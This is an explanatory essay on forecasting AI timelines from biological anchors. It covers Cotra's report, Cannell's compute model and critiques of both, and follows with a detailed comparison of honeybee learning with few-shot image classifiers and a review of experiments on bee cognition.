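Moravec answered with an example in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers, each with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, would have enough computing power in year 14. But those ten would have to make all the discoveries that the thousand would have made, and he doubted that they could, because progress takes so much trial and error. In effect, Moravec conceded a good deal to Hanson, because if trial and error can delay progress, a forecast needs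 an estimate of how much of it remains, and the ladder doesn't include one.

### Biological anchors

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a finished mind. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much it would take to train one. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, is about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI isn't quite the same as human-level AI, but her method compares AI with the human brain.

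*Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the report, describes how the central version gets from a brain to an amount of training:

1. **Running compute.** A brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Allowing for engineers being ten times less efficient than evolution, the model needs 10¹⁶.
2. **Model size.** At about ten FLOP per parameter for each second of experience, the model has 10¹⁵ parameters. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10¹¹.
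3. **Training compute.** Larger models need more training examples. Past trends suggest a total of *H* × 10³⁰ FLOP, which is about 10¹⁴ examples, each lasting *H* seconds, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

*H* is the "horizon", the amount of experience a model needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. For a slot machine, that is about a second. For someone founding a company, it might be ten years. Cotra didn't know which was closer to the truth, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges and added three anchors of other kinds. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised her estimates in 2022:

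| Anchor | Assumption about training | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Comparable to what one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | *H* is 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | *H* is 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | *H* is 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
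| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the last 10 per cent of the weight to the possibility that all these figures were too low. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years does about 10²⁴ FLOP. She thought this was far too little, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones, so she set the lifetime figure much higher. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each doing as much computing as a nematode worm.

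To turn these amounts into a date, she estimated when someone could afford them. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computing to halve every two and a half. She also expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. From these assumptions, she estimated an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

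Cotra used insects to check that her estimates were not wildly wrong. Her reasoning gives a training requirement for a model the size of a human brain, and a smaller one for a model the size of a fly's. If her estimates were ten orders of magnitude too low, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near as capable as even a fruit fly. If they were ten orders too high, those models should already have been as capable as primates or large birds. Neither description of the models seemed right to her.

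The check is useful but imprecise, because it relies on someone's impression of which animal a model resembles, and the models could do only certain tasks. Comparing bees with image classifiers on the same task makes it more precise. An error by a factor of 100,000 might well go unnoticed, and would move the date by many years.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the method that people had raised with him. He still valued it for putting limits on the likely dates, rather than as a precise forecast. If the method is used this way, the lifetime and evolution anchors matter more than their small weights suggest, because they mark the ends of the range.

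### A simpler model

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, proposed doing without horizons altogether. In his model, the ability of the best brains and neural networks follows a single quantity:

*P* = *C* × *T*

*C* is the number of operations per unit of time and *T* is how long the system trains, so *P* is its total training compute. For an animal, *T* is the time it takes to grow up. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, each carrying up to 100 signals a second, and matures in about a million seconds (12 days), which gives 10⁹ × 100 × 10⁶ = 10¹⁷ operations. A human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁵ in total.

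| System | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| DQN, which learned to play Atari games | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo, which played Go at professional level | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which learned to play Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

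Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute and concluded that AI should have become about as capable as a bee between 2012 and 2016 and as a raven between 2016 and 2024, and that it should match people between 2026 and 2032. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2032 at 75 per cent.

The model is appealing because it fits many systems with one variable. It can also explain why elephants are not cleverer than people despite having more neurons, because Cannell counts synapses, and most cells in the cerebellum have only a handful each. He argued that his model passes a test on machine vision that Cotra's method fails. When applied to the brain's visual areas, her formula implies that machines should still have been far from primate-level sight in 2022, but image models were already close to people at recognising objects by then.

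Ranking the networks against animals takes a lot of judgement, however. Cannell guessed that most people would rank DQN near a bee or a lizard, and VPT near a cat. An organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI objected that VPT played nowhere near as well as skilled people, and Cannell withdrew that comparison. Others pointed out that a cat can learn to respond to commands, which VPT had no means of doing. Cannell replied that a cat could not learn to craft diamond tools in Minecraft. Both claims are probably right, which suggests that cats and VPT don't belong on a single scale.

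Another problem at the low end of the scale is that it counts only what an animal learns in its own lifetime. Moravec noted that insect nervous systems seem to be largely hardwired from birth, and that an insect's genome is big enough to specify the connections. A bee gets much of its ability from evolution, which the figure of 10¹⁷ operations doesn't include. Cannell acknowledged that in the smallest brains evolution contributes far more than learning does. A network that matches a bee's lifetime compute therefore lacks most of what made the bee capable, unless its designers or its training data supply it.

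### From a bee to a person, in years

These figures are enough to estimate how long the step from insect-level to human-level AI would take if computing power were all that mattered. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons and synapses as a honeybee.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, cites growth rates from Epoch AI. The compute used to train leading models has been growing 3.6-fold a year. Better algorithms make each operation about three times as useful every year, so "effective" compute, which counts both, grows 10.7-fold a year.

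If only the model's size has to grow, the formula gives 5 ÷ log(3.6) = 5 ÷ 0.556, or 9 years. But a larger model usually needs more training data as well. If parameters and training tokens both grow by a factor of 100,000, training compute grows by a factor of 100,000 × 100,000 = 10¹⁰. This doubles the gap on the logarithmic scale from 5 to 10, so the time also doubles, to 18 years.

| What has to grow from bee to human | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6× a year | Years at 10.7× a year |
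|---|---|---|---|
| Model size only | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Cannell's lifetime compute | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Model size and data equally | 10 | 18 | 10 |

Cannell's figure falls in between because a person takes a thousand times as long as a bee to grow up, not 100,000 times. Starting from a fruit fly instead of a bee adds about a year and a half to the 9 years in the first row and about three years to the 18 years in the last.

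On Cannell's scale, AI went from insect-level to human-level computing power in eleven years. In 2012, AlexNet used about five times as much compute as a growing bee, and in 2023, GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the human figure. But AlexNet could only sort photographs into categories. It was insect-level in computing power and at that chosen task, and could do almost nothing else that a bee does. GPT-4 also lacked the full range of human abilities, even though it exceeded the human figure for compute.

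The growth rate may not last, either. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra expected, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of only 1.3 to the 3.6-fold annual growth. The rest has to come mainly from spending more and training for longer, which is much harder when a training run costs billions of dollars than when it cost thousands.

### Computing power without the right program

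Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. We can plot the first on a graph, but we know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

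He compares the method to reasoning from electricity. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy very differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computing power seems more reasonable only because we understand computation less well. He is still confident that a good enough design would need less computing power than a brain, since neurons are slow and noisy and evolution had little time to refine human intelligence.

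Yudkowsky presents his case as a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for 2010. Readers of *Mind Children* objected that the real Moravec gave that date only for a supercomputer with enough computing power, and expected machines to equal people around 2028. The mistake weakens the example of a failed prediction, but not the argument about what a forecaster needs to know.

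The imaginary Moravec has a good reply. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with as much computing power should not find it very hard to put that power to use. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, the supercomputers of 1988, when this part of the dialogue takes place, should have been better at matching a spider's vision and agility. Robots still lagged behind other kinds of AI in 2022. Cannell's partial explanation was that a chip small and cool enough to fit in a robot moves data in and out of memory at about the rate of a honeybee's brain, so most robots have never had a supercomputer's power. A robot can connect to a larger computer elsewhere, but that creates other problems.

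Other critics stress how little artificial networks resemble brains. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Daniel Kokotajlo, however, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that such differences are almost no evidence that human-level AI is hard to build. He says evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even where a simple, wasteful one would do, so brains would look just as they do even if a simple network ten times their size could match them.

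Kokotajlo draws an analogy with flight. He found that aeroplanes arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, even though in 1900 there was still much about birds that engineers couldn't reproduce or explain, such as how they soar for hours without flapping. He argues that the Wright brothers' experiments helped to determine who flew first, but that the decade was determined by the engines. He thinks network size and training length may play the same role for AI, because extra computing power makes it easier to find a design that works.

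He calls this weak evidence. It is a single case in which we already know which quantity mattered, and nobody yet knows which quantity matters for intelligence. More usefully, he argues that a sceptic has to show that something brains have and machines lack is both necessary for human-level AI and hard to find even with plenty of computing power. His best candidate is learning from little data, since a network that needs more data than a brain also needs more compute to train.

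### What Cotra got wrong

By 2026 there were several years of data to compare with Cotra's forecast. Alexander concludes that her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, and that her main mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but they improved by about 200 per cent. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

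Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of how much compute it took to match AlexNet's performance. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached. She wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Later research suggested that algorithms instead improve faster on difficult tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

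The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 3 × 10²³. Starting from 2020, closing that gap takes 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and just under 11 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later still, about 2050, because she expected growth to slow. John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model and got a date of 2030.

Alexander thinks the anchors held up better. By early 2026, AI could do many tasks that take people hours, and was approaching those that take a day. That made a horizon of seconds look too short, and he doubts that years are necessary. A day, about 86,000 seconds, is in Cotra's medium range. Removing all the other anchors barely changes her result, since the high and low ones roughly cancel. A critic of his review objected that this doesn't support the method, because two implausible extremes can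 cancel without making the middle correct.

Alexander and his critic also disagree about whether a new approach to AI has overtaken the forecast, as Yudkowsky expected. Alexander thinks none has, because AI has improved mostly through more compute and steadily better algorithms. His critic cites models that, from 2024, began to work through a problem at length before answering. They improved by using more compute when they run, which Cotra's model did not track. Alexander considers this change too small to matter across a dozen orders of magnitude.

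The corrected date of 2030 is close to what many forecasters believed in 2026, though this agreement does not show that either forecast is correct. Five years of data showed that Cotra's growth rates were too low, but there are no comparable data on whether 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is the right target.

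## Bees against image classifiers: a measured comparison

Besides her rough check with fruit flies, Cotra made the more specific claim that computer vision models were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute. Eleni Shor tested this claim during an internship at Open Philanthropy, in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), which appeared on LessWrong under the username guicost. Shor found that an image classifier did at least as well as bees on a similar task, using about a thousandth of the computation.

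### Choosing the task

The task was few-shot image classification: sorting pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Researchers call it an *n*-way, *k*-shot task when there are *n* categories and *k* examples of each. For example, someone who sees one picture of each of five kinds of animal, then has to say which kind a sixth picture shows, is doing five-way, one-shot classification.

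Shor wanted a task that mattered for transformative AI. A person uses a few quadrillion times as much compute as a desktop computer to add two numbers, but this doesn't help estimate how much compute transformative AI needs. The ability to learn new tasks quickly is more relevant, because a machine that was very good at it could learn to do economically important work.

Any such comparison also has to account for what the animal already knows. Bees may have inherited knowledge, which nobody can measure, about tasks they evolved to do, and they may be very inefficient at other tasks, as people are at arithmetic. Shor thought that sorting photographs fell somewhere in between, but admitted that the theoretical case for it was not very strong. Shor chose it mainly because biologists had already tested bees on it and computer scientists had tested networks on it. Other bee experiments were less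 suitable. For example, bees can pick out symmetrical shapes about 85 per cent of the time, but that task is much easier than those usually used to test networks.

### What the bees did

The bees' score comes from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. They used pictures from four categories: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Each bee flew through a maze with three chambers.

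1. In the first chamber, the bee saw a sample picture and flew through a hole in it.
2. From the second, it looked through a transparent wall at four more pictures, one from each category.
3. It then flew into the third chamber and landed on a tube in the middle of one of the four. The tube in the correct picture led to sugar water.

The first tube a bee landed on counted as its answer, so a bee guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time.

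Zhang and colleagues trained the bees only to find an exact copy of the sample picture. They used a single set of four pictures and kept moving them so that the bees could not learn a location. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose the copy 60 per cent of the time, and they did as well with new sets of pictures. The final tests contained no exact copy, so a bee might see one round flower as the sample and have to choose a different round flower, perhaps of another colour. The bees still chose the right category about 60 per cent of the time, even when all four pictures were new to them.

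When all four pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, so they weren't following the smell of the sugar. In a separate experiment, bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they weren't grouping pictures just because they couldn't see the difference. However, the sugar stayed in place during the tests, which may have let them learn a little. *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)* (Thompson and Plowright, 2016) reports a similar ability in bumblebees, which learned to use a photograph as a cue to which of four targets held a reward and still beat chance in tests with no reward.

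It is less clear how much understanding the task requires. Zhang and colleagues thought the bees might be comparing simple features, such as a round outline or the horizon in a landscape. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) filmed bees on a test of whether they grasp "above" and "below", and found that the bees could solve it without the concept by flying in a fixed way and inspecting one part of the pattern at a time.

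The 60 per cent figure may, however, understate what bees can do. Shor estimated that the bees saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels. They were no better at finding an exact copy than at finding the right category, which suggests that poor eyesight held them back more than poor learning. In the study *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, honeybees picked the right one of two human faces 86 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent.

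### The matching network

For the image classifiers, Shor chose a test called CIFAR-FS because its pictures are similarly small. It has 100 categories of photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The models on a public leaderboard scored between about 70 and 90 per cent at five-way, one-shot classification. Shor took the lowest score, 72.8 per cent, as the closest to the bees. It came from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019), by Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues. In their model, a neural network called ResNet-12 turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features, and a simple classifier then uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories.

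The bees had four options and the network had five, so Shor adjusted the bees' score. The adjustment treats a classifier as a set of yes-or-no detectors, one for each category, all with the same error rate. If the classifier guesses among the categories whose detectors return yes, or among all of them when none does, an error rate of 21 per cent gives 60 per cent correct with four categories and 54 per cent with five, close to Shor's own estimate of 55. After this adjustment, the network beat the bees by about 18 points, though two of the bees' categories were similar-looking flowers, which made their task harder.

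Shor estimated the network's running compute from a related network, ResNet-18, which needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Scaling this down for fewer layers and a smaller picture gives:

5 × 10⁸ × (12 ÷ 18) × (32 ÷ 112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP

Shor used 2 × 10⁷. The estimate for the bee took more steps, with most of the inputs coming from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report on the computing power of the human brain:

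1. **Synapses.** A billion synapses, each passing on 0.3 signals a second at 10 FLOP per signal, need 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
2. **Neurons.** A million neurons, each needing 10⁴ FLOP/s to determine when it fires, add 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
3. **Share of the brain.** The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning and vision, contain about a third of its neurons. A third of the total is about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
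4. **Time.** If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 4 × 10⁹ × 5 = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Dividing 2 × 10¹⁰ by 2 × 10⁷ gives the ratio of 1,000. The five seconds are a guess based on how many visits the bees made in ten minutes. The brain figures are much less certain. Carlsmith's ranges for a synapse and a neuron put the bee brain anywhere from 2 × 10⁸ to 10¹² FLOP/s, which would make the ratio anything from about 17 to 90,000. These ranges are also for human neurons, and Shor had to assume that bee neurons work the same way.

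### From a ratio to a date

If machines can match a bee with a thousandth of the compute its brain uses, the same ratio might hold for people. Shor applied it to Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and got a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a transformative model. The middle of that range is four orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure of 10¹⁶, which included a tenfold allowance for inefficient engineering. Changing only this estimate in Cotra's model moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035.

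Shor called this calculation very naive and advised readers to move their estimates only to about 2045. The ratio was hardly larger than the uncertainty in the brain estimates, and several features of the comparison favoured the network.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the most important of these was that Lee and colleagues had built their model for this one task. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge distance. Shah suspected that bees would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as drawings, though another commenter doubted it. He also suggested that a bee might know the right answer 90 per cent of the time but sometimes want to go somewhere else.

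Transformative AI would have some of the same advantage over people, since it wouldn't need every human ability. But Shah expected it to need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so he thought it would save less compute relative to a person than the classifier saved relative to a bee. He guessed that the ratio should shrink by a factor of about 50, so transformative AI would need about a twentieth of the brain's compute instead of a thousandth. He agreed with Shor on a date of around 2045.

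### Counting the network's compute again

Shor's figure for ResNet-12 is also too low. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Wibowo, Cioflan and colleagues, 2024) lists 525.3 million multiply-and-add steps for a ResNet-12 on pictures of this size. Each step is two FLOP, so one picture takes about 10⁹ FLOP, roughly 50 times Shor's figure. Scaling down from ResNet-18 gave the wrong answer because ResNet-12 has more parameters, as *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) points out, and does more of its computation before shrinking the picture. The corrected figure lowers the ratio between bee and network from 1,000 to about 20. Shah reached the same number by a different method, and his objections still apply.

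But ResNet-12 was also much more accurate than the bees. Lee and colleagues list an older, smaller network that scored 55.5 per cent on the same test, almost exactly the bees' adjusted score. A standard network of that kind, with four layers of 64 filters, uses only about 2.8 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture. So a ratio not far below 1,000 is about right after all, but for a different network from the one Shor chose.

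Another correction goes in the opposite direction, because the bee had to look at five pictures on each visit, the sample and the four options, and a network doing the same job would have to process all five.

| | ResNet-12 | Small four-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Score on CIFAR-FS | 72.8% | 55.5% |
| FLOP per picture | 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁷ |
| Bee's compute ÷ network's, for one picture | 20 | 700 |
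| The same, for five pictures | 4 | 140 |
| Brain's compute ÷ transformative AI's, after Shah's factor of 50 | 0.08 | 3 |

Cotra's original assumption, that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's compute, corresponds to 0.1 in the last row. The corrected results fall on both sides of a ratio of one, and they differ by less than the uncertainty about the bee's brain. They support her original claim that bees and vision models are roughly comparable, but I don't think they justify moving her date.

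Engineers can also reduce the computation these networks need. Wibowo and colleagues replaced ResNet-12 with a network that needs less than a third as many operations, and lost about two percentage points of accuracy on a related test. The new network ran on a chip that draws about 50 milliwatts. In the bee, perhaps only a small part of the mushroom bodies deals with any one picture. Carlsmith's lowest guess for the share of the human visual cortex that does image classification is 0.3 per cent. If the same share applied to the mushroom bodies, the bee would need only 6 × 10⁷ FLOP, much less than ResNet-12.

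### Learning from few examples

The comparison so far covers only running compute, but the network did most of its learning beforehand. Lee and colleagues' best model trained on 48,000 labelled pictures (80 categories of 600 each), used in 60,000 practice tasks. "One-shot" describes only the last stage of that training. Zhang's bees learned their task from four pictures and about 80 rewarded visits. Shor concluded that bees need orders of magnitude fewer examples to learn a task.

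Experiments that leave out the earlier training show how much it matters. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, tested three kinds of few-shot network on eight sets of pictures. Training first on other categories from the same set raised accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points compared with learning from the few examples alone, though the gain on CIFAR-FS was 13 points. When the earlier pictures came from a different set, the average gain was 24 points.

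A bee doesn't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped its visual system, and a foraging bee has seen many flowers and landscapes. Nobody labelled them, but that may not matter much. When Galan-Cuenca and colleagues gave the networks unlabelled pictures from other sets, this helped almost as much as labelled ones. So the bees' advantage might come from relevant background knowledge, as Shor acknowledged, and not from a better way of learning. This experiment can't separate the two, because nobody can raise a bee without its evolutionary history.

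Once training is included, the network no longer has a clear lead in compute. Each of its practice tasks contained 55 pictures, and training takes about three times as many operations per picture as running:

60,000 × 55 × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP

At Shor's rate for the whole brain, 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a bee that takes a million seconds to mature does about the same amount of computing in that time. Cannell's figure of 10¹⁷ is higher because he assumed that synapses were much more active. The bee also learns much more than one task as it matures.

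### General models on the same kind of test

Since Shor's study, researchers have shown that a network can be good at few-shot classification without being built for it. In *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*, Fifty, Duan and colleagues (2023) took a general image encoder, a network that turns any picture into a list of features, and left it unchanged, but added a second network that compares the labelled examples with the new picture. Without any training on CIFAR-FS, the system scored 70.8 per cent at the five-way, one-shot task, nearly as much as Lee and colleagues' specialised model and well above the bees' 55. The best system trained on the benchmark scored 84.3 per cent.

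General features can also pick up fine distinctions. In *Show Me Examples* (2026), features from DINO, a general encoder, were enough to sort birds into five species with 72 per cent accuracy, given one example of each. These results answer part of Shah's objection, because the same encoder works on many kinds of picture.

That breadth takes more compute. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests encoders including the widely used CLIP ViT-B/16 on eleven sets of pictures, among them aircraft, food and satellite images. CLIP ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters and divides a picture into 196 patches. At two FLOP per parameter for each patch, one picture takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, slightly more than Shor's estimate for the bee. So the thousandfold saving disappears with a general network. A smaller encoder might be enough for a bee's blurry pictures, though, since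 CLIP ViT-B/16 takes in over a hundred times as many pixels.

Models that handle both pictures and language are more general still, but some are poor at this task. *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reported that they trailed simpler methods based on CLIP, even though many contain a CLIP encoder. A later experiment, in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026), tested a small model with 3 billion parameters on pictures from three categories. The categories had made-up names, so that the model couldn't rely on knowing the real ones. After one example of each, it was right 34.4 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Two examples raised this to 77.2 per cent, and five to 85.4 per cent.

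The model's internal features distinguished the categories better than its answers did. In the three-example version of the test, de Senneville and colleagues found a small set of these features that separated the categories with about 90 per cent accuracy. This was a small model, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Still, a system that writes fluent text can do worse than expected on a task that a bee can manage.

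### What one match says about the ladder

Cotra's forecast starts from the brain's compute, so it needs a ratio for converting that into machine compute. The bee study estimates this ratio for one animal and one task. If networks had needed a million times as much compute as bees, there would be little reason to trust the same method for people. Shor saw the absence of such a gap as modest support for biological anchors, and that conclusion still holds after the corrections.

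The ratio of machine compute to brain compute depends heavily on the task. To add numbers, a machine needs a few quadrillion times less compute than a person. To sort small photographs, a specialised network may need tens or hundreds of times less than a bee, while a general encoder may need about as much as a bee. Forecasting human-level AI from the bee result requires assuming that roughly the same ratio holds for a brain 100,000 times larger and for tasks, such as language, that bees cannot do.

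Comparisons with other animals could test part of that assumption. Pigeons and monkeys can also sort photographs into categories, so researchers could match a network to each and see whether the ratio changes with brain size. That would still cover only one skill. A commenter on Shor's post proposed a more demanding test at the insect level, which is to combine the best available algorithms in a drone and see how much of a bee's behaviour it can reproduce.

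## What insects can do, and whether any machine does all of it

Biologists have taught bees to sort photographs, recognize abstract relations, compare small numbers and move objects to reach food. These results affect two premises of the forecast, because the more an insect can do, the longer AI will take to match one, but the shorter the step from there to human level.

The biologist Martin Giurfa argued in *Social Learning in Insects* (2012) that the critical question about such feats is how insects achieve them. A bee may pass a test in a much simpler way than a person would, and most of the disagreement is about whether bees do this.

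### Same and different

In 2001, Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees could learn the relations "same" and "different". *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes the design. Each bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze. One arm of the maze showed blue and the other yellow, and the arm that matched the sample led to sugar water. The sample changed during training, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing blue.

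After 60 trials, the researchers replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal stripes, which these bees had not seen in training. The bees still tended to choose the match. Bees trained on stripes did the same with colours, and others transferred the rule from smells to colours. Bees could also learn the opposite rule, choosing whichever option differed from the sample. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that they were right about 75 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. The rule took them much longer to learn than a simple association between a smell and food, which takes a bee about three trials.

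Some critics attribute the result to flower constancy, a bee's habit of returning to the same kind of flower. Giurfa answers that bees stay with a flower because it has fed them, whereas the sample in the maze gave no food. The habit also would not lead a bee to choose the option that differed from the sample.

Cope and colleagues offer an explanation for both rules. In the mushroom bodies, many cells respond up to 50 per cent less to something the bee has just encountered, and the effect lasts for several minutes. In their model, the option that matches the sample therefore produces a weak response, and the other option a strong one. A second set of neurons has a high threshold, so only the strong response activates it. These neurons signal novelty for any colour or smell, so the model only has to learn whether to approach or avoid new things. The simplest version has five units. A fuller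 version, based on the known anatomy of a bee's brain, learned at about the same rate as real bees and could also learn ordinary associations.

The high threshold is an assumption, and nobody has shown that bees solve the task this way. Giurfa welcomes the model as evidence that a small circuit can support a concept. But detecting novelty would be enough to pass this test, and that is much less than a general ability to reason about relations.

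### Zero and other small numbers

Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained some honeybees to choose the picture with fewer shapes and others to choose the one with more. The training pictures had between one and six shapes. A correct choice earned sugar water and a wrong one tonic water, which tastes bitter to bees, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Scarlett Howard Learns From the Bees She Teaches* (2020). Bees that had learned "fewer" often chose an empty picture over one with shapes, though they had never seen an empty one before. *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018) compares their understanding to that of grey parrots, non-human primates and preschool children. The French research agency CNRS, in *Bees and the thought of naught* (2018), called the result proof that insects are capable of mathematical abstraction.

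However, pictures with more shapes differ in other ways too. Howard's team kept the total black area constant, but more shapes still meant more edge and more alternation between dark and light (higher spatial frequency). An empty picture has no edges, so a bee that had learned to choose the picture with less edge would choose the empty one without any idea of number.

MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested this with 20 honeybees and pictures from the same set. They trained half the bees to choose the picture with more shapes and half to choose the one with fewer, until each bee got at least eight out of ten choices right. With new shapes, the bees were right 71 per cent of the time. The researchers then offered pictures with equal numbers of shapes but different amounts of edge. Bees relying on number should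 have had no preference, but about two-thirds of the choices followed the edges and related cues. When these cues conflicted with number, 63 per cent of choices went against number.

MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine neurons, of which seven respond to spatial frequency, one makes the decision and one signals reward or punishment. The network has no representation of number. After the same training as Howard's bees, it reproduced the bees' main results, including their choice of the empty picture.

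Howard and several of her original co-authors replied in *Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the critics' calculations left out low spatial frequencies, the coarse patterns of light and dark that are fundamental to how bees see. After redoing the calculations with these included, they concluded that spatial frequency had not driven the bees' choices. In Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test*, Zanon says that what remains is "actual sensitivity to number". The reply weakens the nine-neuron explanation, which depends on spatial frequency alone. It less clearly explains why real bees went against number in MaBouDi's test, where edge length and the area the shapes spanned also varied.

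Bees that do use number may work it out by inspecting items one at a time, whereas people can see two or three objects at a glance. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* filmed bumblebees as they learned to tell two items from four, or one from three. The bees inspected the items in turn, took longer over larger numbers, and returned to an item they had already inspected less than 1 per cent of the time. A bee could pass the test by noticing how long the inspection took. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy* shows that this way of inspecting items might need very little circuitry. Its network of four neurons receives the changes in brightness along a real bee's flight path, and prompts the simulated bee to leave once it has passed too many items. Four neurons are enough because the flight path already presents the items one at a time.

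### Balls, strings and puzzle boxes

Other experiments test whether bees can handle objects in ways their ancestors never needed to. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017) describes one in which bumblebees had to roll a ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water. Ten bees each watched a trained bee do this three times and then succeeded in almost every trial of their own, according to *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* (Milius, 2017). Two other groups learned less well. One saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet, and the other only found the ball already at the centre with the reward.

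The trained bees always moved the furthest of three balls, because during their training the nearer ones would not move. The observers mostly chose the nearest ball, even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen. In Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning*, Loukola takes this as a sign that the observers had improved on the method rather than copied it.

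Less impressive explanations are possible. The bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson told Milius that bees drag nesting material backwards, much as they moved the balls, and remove grubs from the nest in a similar way. Bennett Galef, who studies social learning, wanted to know how untrained bees react to a ball. An observing bee might also have learned only that a ball at the centre goes with food, and then started with the closest ball. An earlier string-pulling experiment gives another reason for caution. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (Alem, Perry and colleagues, 2016) reports that few bumblebees solved the problem unaided, but many could learn it in stages or from a demonstrator. It attributes the spread of the skill to simple forms of learning.

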